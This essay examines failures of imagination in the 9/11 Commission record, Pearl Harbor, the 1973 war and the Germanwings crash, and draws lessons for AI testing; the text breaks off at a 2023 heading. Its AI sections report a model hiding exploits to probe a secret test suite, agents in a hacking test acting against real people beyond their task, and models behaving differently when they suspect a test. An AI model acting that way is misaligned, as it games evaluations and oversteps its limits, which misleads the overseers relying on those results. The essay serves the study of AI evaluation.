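# Failures of imagination in security and intelligence, and what they suggest for testing AI

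## What a failure of imagination is, and why it matters for AI testing

In security and intelligence work, a failure of imagination occurs when a defender doesn't think of an attack, or thinks of it but doesn't take it seriously enough to prepare. The 9/11 Commission did much to popularize the phrase. Its chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* listed imagination among four kinds of failure behind the attacks of September 2001. People have made the same complaint in fields as different as airport screening and computer chip design. Skilled defenders have repeatedly missed attacks that their plans and tests left out, and the people who now test AI systems may do the same.

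We can answer part of that question from the misses on record. But they differ greatly in kind, and the answer depends a good deal on which ones we count.

### The basic terms

A threat model is the defender's working list of who might attack, by what means and against what. A museum's list might include burglars at the skylight, a visitor with a knife and a curator who sells from the storeroom. The glossary entry *threat modeling* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. *Explore Terms*, a glossary from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines "attack surface" as the set of ways in which an adversary can get into a system and potentially do damage. A threat model never covers the whole attack surface, and the defender is open to surprise from whatever it leaves out.

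A red team is a group assigned to find weaknesses by thinking or acting as an attacker. For example, a hospital might pay two strangers to put on white coats and try to reach its drug storeroom.

In computing, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system break its own security rules, and an exploit is an input or procedure that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if it shows any customer's order to anyone who types the order number into the address bar. A short program that counts through the numbers and saves every home address would be an exploit.

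An AI evaluation, run before or after release, tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. A tester might put a model on a practice network, tell it to steal a particular file and record how far it gets. To learn about tendencies, the tester might leave the answers to an exam in a folder and see whether the model opens the folder.

### Four kinds of miss

Imagine that thieves empty a bank's vault over a holiday weekend by tunnelling up through the floor from a neighbouring cellar. On Tuesday the staff find a hole. The hole looks the same whichever of these histories lies behind it:

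- Nobody conceived of the attack. The bank's threat model covered the door, the staff and the cash van, and the floor was just a floor.
- Somebody conceived of it and somebody else dismissed it. A night guard brought up tunnels, and the manager replied that no thief would dig for three weeks with a police station on the corner.
- The bank accepted the danger but never tested for it or acted on it. The board approved a vibration sensor, the sensor arrived, and it sat in its box.
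- The bank looked and did not find. Surveyors bored test holes under the vault and missed the old coal chute that the thieves later used.

The distinction matters because these failures need very different remedies. A bank that never thought of the floor needs new sources of ideas, perhaps a red team that is free to ignore the existing plan. Failing that, it needs defences that work without anyone guessing the route, such as keeping less cash in the building. The bank whose guard already had the right idea needs a way to give a guard's worry a fair hearing, with a written reason when the manager turns it down. The sensor still in its box is a problem for whoever runs budgets and deadlines. The surveyors needed more test holes, better instruments and some estimate of their coverage, the share of the existing attack routes that a search has found.

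Strictly, then, only the bank that never thought of the floor lacked imagination. People usually use the term more loosely and would include the manager too. That is somewhat fair, because he could picture a tunnel but not a thief patient enough to spend three weeks on it.

Whether anyone "conceived of" an attack also depends on how specifically it is described, since every bank lists burglars as a threat. A workable rule is to describe the attack in just enough detail to change the defence. "Burglars" suggests a better lock on the door, which would not stop someone tunnelling through the floor. Dismissing a threat is not always a mistake, either. A bank with money for only one improvement may choose to protect the cash van rather than guard against a tunnel, be right about the odds, and still lose the contents of its vault.

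### The worry about AI

Evaluators design tests for an AI system around the dangers they can think of. A system more capable than its evaluators may have options they cannot conceive of, in which case a clean result reflects the limits of the tests as much as the safety of the system. Some mistakes with such a system may also leave no chance to try again.

Versions of this worry are common. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) urges attention to an argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that human concepts and imagination may not be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the related formal point that if the system under test can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and others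 too, the extra distinctions leave no trace in anything the evaluator sees. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more balanced. It argues that greater capability can uncover ways to exploit a badly chosen criterion that a weaker system would never have found, but can also uncover better solutions, and that a strategy is not harmful merely because nobody foresaw it.

In the bank example, this worry corresponds to the floor that nobody thought of. AI testers can also dismiss a warning, fail to install a sensor, or search and find nothing, but those failures would call for more ordinary fixes.

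### What AI evaluations consist of in late 2026

The most common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes several others. Audits can combine benchmarks with open-ended testing and a review of the developer's methods. In dangerous-capability tests, evaluators try to draw out skills such as hacking or knowledge of biological weapons, while propensity tests assess how readily a system would use them. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without the AI's help.

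One well-known example of such a test is the "time horizon" used by the nonprofit METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and then had AI models attempt them. METR updated the measure in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). This suggests that designing good tests still depends largely on people.

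Developers publish their results in system cards. These are technical reports on how they built, tested and deployed a system, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is a fair example. It covers seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's safety policy, cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside testers for some.

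Anthropic built its tests for weapons risk around two explicit threat models. In one, the model meaningfully helps a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the other, it replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company concluded that the model had reached the first level of capability but not the second, with some uncertainty. It called a test of online influence campaigns inconclusive, because the model had apparently reached the top of the scale and the targets were simulated people. The card also has a section on potential blind spots in the company's automated audit of behaviour. The card for the November successor, Mythos 5.2, follows much the same plan, judging by the running commentary in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

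Outside testers work with whatever access the developer grants. For its study of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, METR (2026) had the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Even so, the result was hard to interpret because the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the task's secret test suite.

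Assessors sometimes see evidence that they are not free to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, though the assessors could state their broadest conclusions about risk.

Realistic tests can cause problems of their own. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a hacking test in which the UK institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work about the end of September. In an artificial setting, however, the model may recognise that it is being tested. In 43 percent of the transcripts from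 an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites this figure and objects that the company gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changes as a result, or in which direction.

Very little of this effort goes toward dangers that nobody has listed, according to the count in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). Most of the safety benchmarks in that review test for predefined risks with predetermined triggers. Thirty-three deal with behaviour that researchers anticipate but do not yet understand, and two with wholly unforeseen behaviour. That low number may reflect the limits of benchmarks more than a lack of diligence, since somebody has to write the questions and it is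 not obvious what a benchmark of the unforeseen would contain. More generally, Casper and colleagues say bluntly that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers observe is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

### What a precedent has to show

Stories about surprised defenders are easy to find, but they often prove little. A story is informative about AI testing only if it establishes three things.

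Missing an attack is a failure of imagination only if the attack was possible when the defenders were looking. If an attack demonstrated today depends on tools that did not exist ten years ago, reviewers at that time did not overlook it.

To count as a failure of imagination, a miss must also have happened while competent people were looking at roughly the right thing. We learn nothing about the limits of guards from a burglary at an unlocked shed that nobody was guarding. Many famous software flaws sat for years in code that anyone could read, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds unless somebody qualified read the code with security in mind.

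We also need to know why the threat was missed, which is usually the hardest part to establish. Otherwise we can't tell the bank that never thought of the floor from the bank that left its sensor in the box. Many cases like the second bank would be a good reason to manage AI testing better, but they would be weak evidence that testers cannot conceive of what a capable system might do.

Hindsight distorts this judgement. The 9/11 Commission opened its chapter on imagination with a warning about it from Roberta Wohlstetter's work on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Investigators who can open every file will nearly always find someone who once mentioned something like the attack. The night guard's remark about tunnels reads as a warning because there turned out to be a tunnel. Other employees may have worried that same year about helicopters, a bribed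 cleaner or gas in the ventilation, but nobody goes back to look for those memos. Hindsight therefore tends to make investigators conclude that someone foolishly dismissed an attack that no one had seriously conceived. The defenders have the opposite incentive, because they can't be blamed for missing an attack that nobody could have imagined. The fairest check is to read the warning alongside everything else that reached the same desk in the same months, and to ask what would have made it stand out.

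Selection is a separate problem, and more careful reading does not fix it. People remember failures but often don't notice successes. Suppose that guards at a chain of banks stop 990 of 1,000 attempted break-ins, and that newspapers cover all ten successful break-ins and ten of the failed ones. A reader of the newspapers would conclude that the guards fail half the time, when the true rate is one in a hundred. Even the true rate leaves out thieves whom the guards deterred from trying. The record can also understate failures, because some never come to light, such as a spy who is never caught or a software flaw that an intruder uses for years without leaving a trace.

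A collection of famous surprises can show that competent defenders miss possible attacks and how they miss them, but not how often. To work out how often, testers have to know or estimate how much there was to find. They can do this, for instance, by planting flaws in advance or by having several people search the same target independently and comparing what each finds.

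## The 9/11 Commission's finding and what its own record shows

In July 2004 the ten members of the 9/11 Commission, five Republicans and five Democrats, unanimously agreed that the attacks had revealed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In the executive summary, they called the failure of imagination the most important of the four. The *Los Angeles Times* article "9/11 Report Assails Failures" quoted the chairman, Thomas Kean, as also blaming "above all, a failure of imagination".

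The commissioners used "imagination" for two different complaints, and they had better evidence for one than for the other. One complaint was that leaders knew Osama bin Laden was dangerous but did not grasp how many people al Qaeda might kill or how soon. The leaders had some excuse, because al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. A few months before the attacks, the man who had run analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center until 1999 was still advising against rebuilding all of counterterrorism around "catastrophic" terrorism, since most terrorism was not catastrophic. Even Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House and worried about al Qaeda more than almost anyone there, underestimated the scale. On 4 September 2001 he sent the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, an angry note challenging her to imagine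 the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans. The attacks a week later killed more than 2,600 people at the World Trade Center alone.

The other complaint is that nobody was ready for an attack in which hijackers used an airliner as a missile. The Commission's own evidence on this point weakens its finding of a failure of imagination. The commissioners partly admitted this when they wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined".

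### Who had thought of it

By 2001 the idea of crashing a plane into a famous building was at least 27 years old. The 9/11 Commission recalls in its endnotes that Samuel Byck tried to seize a plane at Baltimore's airport in 1974 and make the pilots fly it into the White House. Police shot him, and he killed himself with the plane still on the ground. In 1994 a private plane crashed onto the White House's south lawn. The same year an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The Eiffel Tower theory rests on press speculation about one passenger's report, so it deserves less weight than the rest.

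In early 1995, Abdul Hakim Murad told the Philippine authorities that he and Ramzi Yousef had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. Yousef had organised the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center, and the two men had been preparing in Manila to blow up a dozen American airliners over the Pacific.

The Gore Commission's report, by contrast, did not mention suicide hijackings or aircraft as weapons. President Clinton set up the commission under Vice President Al Gore to examine aviation security after TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996. According to the 9/11 Commission, the Gore Commission's members thoroughly consulted experts inside and outside government. They concentrated on bombs placed aboard planes, like those the Manila plotters had been building. They learned from the plan that Murad and Yousef had prepared and left out the one the two had only discussed, as most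 sensible people would have done. The members also criticized lax screening of passengers and hand luggage, but the hijackers of 2001 carried small blades that the rules most likely allowed.

Two more reports arrived in 1998. In August the intelligence agencies heard that some Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, thought this improbable because Libyan planes faced airspace restrictions and lacked the range. This reasoning was sound for a plane flown from Libya, but it did not apply to a flight hijacked out of Boston. The FAA could not corroborate the report, doubted the source, and closed the file a year later. In September a man walked into an American consulate in East Asia and warned of a plot to fly a plane full of explosives into an American city. Nobody could corroborate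 his warning either.

Clarke took the danger more seriously than most, which he credited more to Tom Clancy's novels than to anything the intelligence agencies had sent him. Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot flying a jumbo jet into the Capitol. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service how they could respond. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base, but would need rules of engagement from the President and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended with no clear resolution.

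Three years later, according to the 9/11 Commission's executive summary, authority to shoot reached the air defence sector 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane crashed, and nobody passed it on to the fighter pilots. Clarke's exercise had found almost the same gap. Closing it would probably not have saved the towers, because the second plane hit only 17 minutes after the first.

The Learjet scenario also differed from the real attack. Clarke's terrorists used a business jet with explosives and no passengers aboard, while the 2001 hijackers took airliners carrying passengers and relied on full fuel tanks instead of explosives. The two attacks would look much alike to a fighter pilot, but someone preparing for the Learjet would have no particular reason to think about cabin crews or cockpit doors.

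An FAA intelligence note of 4 August 1999, on the threat of a hijacking by bin Laden, is the document that comes closest to the real plan. Its analysts described a few main scenarios, including a "suicide hijacking operation". They believed that al Qaeda would hijack a plane mainly to free prisoners such as Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", who was then in an American prison. They therefore judged a suicide hijacking unlikely, an "option of last resort", because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the prisoners' release.

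The analysts had some basis for assuming that motive. The President's daily intelligence brief of 4 December 1998 had reported that bin Laden was involved in planning such a hostage-taking. But al Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998, killing 224 people, without trying to bargain. The analysts had imagined the attack but misjudged the attackers. The CIA could have helped them understand the attackers, but it wrote no assessment of hijacking scenarios.

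People in two other organisations partly anticipated the use of hijacked airliners as weapons. In March 2000 a trial attorney at the Justice Department, apparently on his own initiative, wrote 34 pages on the law of shooting down aircraft and argued that a fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy virtually any building in the world. Planners at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, held exercises against aircraft used as weapons, but only aircraft arriving from overseas. Somebody suggested that a 2001 exercise called Positive Force include a hijacked airliner crashing into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea early on because they found it too unrealistic and it would have distracted from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

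### Four steps that nobody took for aircraft

American intelligence officers spent decades after Pearl Harbor working out how to avoid another surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission summarized their methods in four steps. Analysts consider how an enemy might attack. They then identify signs that the enemy is preparing the most dangerous versions, and agencies collect intelligence on those signs where feasible. Finally, the government adopts defences that would deflect the attack or at least give earlier warning of it. The Commission checked whether each step had been carried out for attacks using aircraft.

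The Counterterrorist Center never took the first step. It did no red-team exercise to work out how al Qaeda would use a plane, although suicide attacks had become a main tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists. The commissioners believed that such an exercise would soon have exposed the plan's hardest requirement, finding someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet. Al Qaeda had never had such a person before. The eventual plot partly supports the commissioners' view. Only four of the nineteen hijackers had trained as pilots. Three of them began their American training in 2000 and the fourth took a refresher course in Arizona in 2001, so meeting the requirement left traces for at least a year.

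The second step, listing the signs of such an attack, follows easily from the first. If the enemy needs jet pilots, one sign is a suspected extremist enrolling at a flight school or trying to buy an advanced simulator. The Center drew up no such list, so the third step, telling collectors to watch for the signs, was impossible too.

Two of the signs appeared anyway. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists' interest in aircraft training in Arizona. On 16 August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui on immigration charges after he aroused suspicion at a Minnesota flight school by asking for fast-track training on large jets. He was described as a man who wanted flight training in order to use an aeroplane in a terrorist act. By 23 August George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, had received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing led to no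 action. Nobody had told its readers what an extremist learning to fly might be a sign of. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until 11 September, and its assistant director for counterterrorism learned of the case weeks after Tenet did.

The fourth step would have required someone to examine the defences aboard an aircraft and around it. The FAA reacted to specific and credible threats, but it did not ask what would happen if a threat of this kind proved real. The commissioners thought that any serious look would have suggested searching the passengers whom the screening computer had picked out, putting air marshals on domestic flights, hardening cockpit doors and telling crews to expect a different kind of hijacker. Airlines trained crews not to confront hijackers, which is good advice when the hijackers want to land and negotiate. The screening computer did pick out several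 of the nineteen men, and staff responded by looking more closely at their checked bags in case one held a bomb.

This is why the Commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The commissioners found one important exception, because analysts had applied the methods to al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So the skills still existed, and officials had used them on the threat that frightened them most. The verdict also leaves open whether using the methods would have worked. The commissioners said they could not know whether any single step or series of steps would have defeated the plotters, who were flexible. Clarke conceded that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had accepted it at once.

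### Sorting the misses

So many agencies were involved that whether "the government" had imagined the attack depends on which officials we consider. The table sorts each item by what the people who handled it did with it.

| Item | What came of it | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Murad's statement, 1995 | No American analysis of the method followed | Conceived, not acted on |
| Gore Commission | Its report never mentioned the method | Never conceived, so far as the report shows |
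| Report of a Libyan plot, 1998 | The FAA doubted it and closed the file | Conceived, dismissed |
| Clarke's Learjet exercise, 1998 | Officials found the gap and left it open | Accepted, not acted on |
| FAA note, August 1999 | Analysts called a suicide hijacking a last resort | Conceived, dismissed |
| NORAD's airliner into the Pentagon | Planners found it unrealistic | Conceived, dismissed |
| An airliner hijacked inside the United States | NORAD planned only for flights from overseas | Never conceived, at NORAD |
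| Moussaoui's arrest, August 2001 | Tenet heard of it, with no effect on warning | Sign seen, not acted on |
| Extra screening on the day | Staff checked the hijackers' bags for bombs | Looked for something else |

Some of these are arguable. In the NORAD row, the distinction between domestic and overseas flights matters because it changes how long the defence has to respond. Planners assumed that a hijacked plane from overseas would give them time to identify the target and send up fighters. A plane that takes off from Boston gives them minutes, and nobody at NORAD seems to have planned for that. In Clarke's exercise, however, the Learjet did take off inside the country, and Pentagon officials were present. Some defence officials had therefore heard the idea, but it never reached the people who wrote air defence plans.

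The last row does not fit the scheme well, because the staff were searching for a different attack.

For the method of attack, the record mostly shows ideas that people dismissed or did not carry forward. Only the Gore Commission and NORAD's domestic blind spot look like a lack of ideas. "Failure of imagination" better fits the other complaint, about the scale of the threat. Officials could say that al Qaeda was dangerous, but they were still spending far less on it than on containing Serbia.

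### One warning among tens of thousands

Clarke's testimony offered the best defence of the people who missed the threat of suicide hijacking. He said a warning about it would have been one more speculative theory at a time when the government was receiving tens of thousands, "probably hundreds of thousands", of warnings about terrorist threats.

This convincingly explains why nobody predicted the date and the targets. Most of the warnings in the summer of 2001 pointed overseas. A 1995 national estimate had listed a wide range of vulnerable targets: the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation. Hindsight also makes the reports about aircraft stand out more than they did at the time.

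The reply works less well for the method of attack, because analysts had already done the sorting. The FAA's note listed suicide hijacking among a few possibilities, not thousands. Analysts could evidently also pick out a subject when somebody wanted it. The 9/11 Commission counted more than 40 articles relating to bin Laden in the President's daily briefs between 20 January and 10 September 2001. Each brief held six to eight articles, so if it appeared six days a week, roughly one article in every 30 or 40 concerned him.

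Under the four steps, an analyst starts with a method of attack, works out what the attacker must do first, and looks for that. The reply also wrongly assumes that the analyst starts with the pile of intelligence. The narrower search still produces false leads, but there is much less to search. Suppose that 5,000 foreigners were training at American flight schools in a given year and that four of them were plotters. A background check that wrongly flagged one innocent student in a hundred would have left about 50 names to investigate. That is a lot of work, but not unreasonable for a bureau that had 70 full investigations related to al Qaeda open that August. That error rate is optimistic, and a check that flagged one in ten would have produced 500 names. We can't know whether the FBI would have found the four plotters.

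Some defences work without anyone identifying a particular plot in advance. A cockpit door that stays shut works against a hijacker on any flight on any day. But somebody has to decide that hijackers may want to fly the plane themselves, and pay for the doors before anyone has died that way. The commissioners acknowledged how hard that is when they wrote that a costly change in NORAD's posture would have been "a tough sell" before any such attack had happened. Cost is a fair point in the officials' defence, and counting warnings misses it. Truck bombs had killed hundreds of people, and in 2000 a boat full of explosives had killed seventeen sailors on the USS *Cole*. An official with one budget and those facts would have had trouble putting cockpit doors first.

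### What the critics dispute

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, attacked the report in a newspaper review in 2004 and expanded the argument into a book the following year. According to the publisher's summary, Posner held that the Commission's analysis was superficial, that its proposals for reorganisation were unsound, and that it exaggerated the benefits of centralising control over intelligence. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, took from the book the pessimistic message that there are strong limits on what anyone can do to prevent serious surprise attacks, that the country has probably reached them already, and that reforms may solve some problems while making others worse.

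The Commission's record supports about half of Posner's argument. Missed chances are easy to list afterwards, and a list does not prove that reorganising the agencies would have caught any of them. But it is harder to see how the government could have reached the limits of a method it had not applied to this attack. Posner's side answers that not trying is part of the limit. Attention is scarce, analysts had focused on weapons of mass destruction, and different priorities would have left some other threat neglected. That may be right. If so, the lesson concerns how officials ration attention, and telling them to be more imaginative will not help much.

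Posner also complained of a "misguided quest for unanimity", a phrase that Anderson quotes. The wish for unanimity may also explain the Commission's use of the word "imagination", since ten commissioners from two parties can all sign a finding that blames no particular person.

Falkenrath (2004), in *The 9/11 Commission Report*, objected that the Commission's discussion of the four failures neither explains how different policies could have prevented the attacks nor identifies the officials responsible, and that its recommendations do not follow from its history. He had been a deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, so he was not a neutral party, but he admired much of the Commission's report and thought its first nine chapters, the history, should become a basic text. He is surely right that the report does not show how the attacks could have been prevented, at least where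 aircraft are concerned. A list of telltale signs could plausibly have led to a watch on flight schools, then to Moussaoui, and then to the nineteen hijackers, but the commissioners established none of this beyond Moussaoui's arrest. On who was responsible, they came close to an answer without naming anyone. They wrote that nobody in the government had taken on the job of warning about domestic vulnerabilities, which makes it difficult to say who failed at it.

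The commission's remedy has also drawn doubt. The commission observed that people don't usually associate imagination with bureaucracies, so it said the government should find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" it. The columnist Geyer, in *Intelligence*, looked through the rest of the report for recommendations on how to do this and found no real ones. When she asked James Thompson, one of the commissioners, he told her that the idea was very difficult to advocate and to understand, "much less to institutionalize".

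In *Bureaucracy, Imagination and U.S. Domestic Security Policy*, Bougen and O'Malley (2009) asked how security bureaucracies can apply imagination to terrorist tactics and build measures from it. Imagination does not obviously fit in a bureaucracy, because people value imagination for experiment and bureaucracies for set procedures and clear responsibility.

Geyer's complaint is a little unfair, because the four steps are a routine for turning a frightening idea into a defence. But the record suggests that the routine mattered most after the first step. The FAA's analysts, a trial attorney and a reader of thrillers had all supplied versions of the idea, but none of them had a procedure that obliged somebody else to take it up or write down why not. A bureaucracy should be good at running such a procedure. The analysts who dismissed suicide hijacking in 1999 did write down their reason, and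 it could have been checked. A CIA specialist on al Qaeda who had to sign off on the sentence about bargaining for prisoners might well have objected to it.

### The locked door

The 9/11 Commission listed hardening cockpit doors among the measures missed before the attacks. Soon after the attacks, the FAA required American airlines to fit reinforced doors by April 2003, and other countries adopted similar rules. The new doors could resist a determined intruder, and on many aircraft they had an electronic lock. On an Airbus A320, a crew member who gets no answer from the cockpit can type an emergency code into a keypad outside, and the door opens after a short delay. The delay gives a pilot inside time to refuse by moving a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for several minutes. Without this option, a hijacker could get in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the code.

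On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The descent into the French Alps took about ten minutes, and the cockpit recorder picked up the captain calling out, knocking, and then what sounded like heavy blows against the door. All 150 people on board died.

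The lock worked as its designers intended. They assumed that the attacker would be in the cabin and the person to protect would be in the cockpit, so they let whoever was inside keep the door locked. The danger of a pilot deliberately crashing the plane was already known. The 9/11 Commission's own chapter mentions EgyptAir Flight 990, which crashed into the sea off Massachusetts in 1999, most likely because one of its pilots had seized the controls. The captain had stepped out, but no lock kept him from returning to the cockpit, where he tried and failed to pull the plane up. In November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner waited until his co-pilot had left, locked him out, and flew the plane into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. In the sixteen months between that crash and Germanwings, airlines in much of the world continued to let one pilot stay alone in the cockpit.

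This does not make the cockpit doors a mistake. Nobody knows how many hijackers they have deterred, and a door that people outside could always open would have been little use on 11 September. American airlines already had a cheap partial remedy: they sent a flight attendant into the cockpit whenever a pilot left, so that someone would be there to open the door. European regulators recommended the same within days of the Germanwings crash, but relaxed the advice the following year to let airlines decide for themselves.

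## Other surprise attacks: missing ideas or dismissed warnings

Before September 2001, many American officials had come across the idea of crashing a hijacked plane into a building, and most of them had set it aside. That might be unique to one attack and one government. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the attacks that surprised Israel in October 1973 and October 2023 are useful comparisons because inquiries and historians have worked out who had which documents and often what they thought of them.

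### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. The Americans had been reading Japan's secret diplomatic code for more than a year. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, explained in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) how the attack could still surprise them. She distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the many reports that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Some clues got lost among signs that Japan would move south, or north into Siberia. The signs of a move south were right, since Japan also invaded Malaya and bombed the Philippines within hours of the raid on Hawaii.

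Other clues moved slowly through the bureaucracy or were blocked by security restrictions. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers translated the message in October, but nobody sent it to the commanders in Hawaii. According to the US Army history *Uncertain Oracle*, Washington had no central office to combine the intelligence, so no one person had all the signals at once.

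American officials had considered the possibility of a raid on Pearl Harbor. The navy had rehearsed one in an exercise in 1932. In January 1941 the navy secretary, Frank Knox, wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet there. Two months later the senior army and navy airmen in Hawaii said that the most likely and most dangerous threat to the island was an air attack, probably from carriers. They wanted daily patrols in every direction but did not have enough aircraft to keep them up. The army's commander in Hawaii was more worried about sabotage by local residents, so he had his planes parked close together where sentries could watch them, which made them easy targets from the air.

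The Americans had therefore recognized the danger of a carrier raid but not acted on it. Their failure over torpedoes was closer to a missing idea. In February 1941 the navy advised that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed about 75 feet of water, and Pearl Harbor was about 40 feet deep. In June it corrected this, saying that shallower drops were possible but that an attack in deep water was much more likely. The battleships had no nets around them in December, and the Japanese had fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins to stop them diving into the mud.

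In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations" more than any lack of skill in reading signals. He meant that officials fixed on a few dangers because they were familiar, whether or not they were likely. This is a little different from having no ideas, since Knox had the right idea but the army in Hawaii was expecting saboteurs. Schelling's explanation, reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), still holds up. He argued that budget hearings, diplomacy and public debate all seem to need a few vivid, simple dangers, and that the busy officials who handle them must also plan for subtler ones.

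Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) disputes the usual reading of the case. According to the review *Constructing Cassandra* (2017), Dahl argues that the Americans had too few specific signals, and that better sorting would not have given them a warning they could use. This seems right about the decoded messages, because Tokyo did not tell its diplomats about the raid, but the patrols would not have required any signal.

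### The war of October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel won the war, but 2,656 Israelis died, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis came to call this assumption "the concept". It was sound at first, because it rested on well-placed sources and described what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, actually thought. In late 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had, but the analysts continued to assume he would wait.

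Israel had evidence of the coming attack. Egyptian troops and bridging equipment had gathered at the Suez Canal, supposedly for an exercise. King Hussein of Jordan had warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, in person. At the start of October, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Southern Command, wrote that the exercise could be cover for a real crossing, but his superior did not pass the paper on. Late on 5 October, an Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Israel's leaders believed this enough to start calling up reserves in the morning, but the army had planned on a day or two of warning, and the attack came at two that afternoon.

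The cabinet set up the Agranat Commission (1974) that November to examine what officials had known about the enemy's intentions and how they had assessed it. The commission blamed a stubborn attachment to the concept, as well as the intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, for promising the army a timely warning that he could not guarantee. It called for the dismissal of the chief of staff, the head of Southern Command and Zeira, and Meir resigned soon afterwards.

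Of the three surprises, this is the clearest case of defenders imagining an attack and dismissing it. The dismissal was less foolish than it looks, because the army had raised its readiness over similar signs in the spring of 1973, at some expense, and no war came. Zeira had called war unlikely that time too. Oren, in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, adds that "concept" has become an insult in Israel, though nobody can plan an operation without working assumptions. But nobody had said what evidence would count against this concept.

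After the war, Military Intelligence set up a small devil's advocate office to argue against its own estimates. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, describes a similar, largely unknown programme that American intelligence started after the same war.

The Israeli office has been right on at least one important occasion. In 2006 a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off Lebanon and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's defences against such missiles because naval intelligence had denied that Hezbollah had them. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, the devil's advocate had argued from existing reports that Hezbollah did have them, but the objection did not change what the crew did.

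### 7 October 2023

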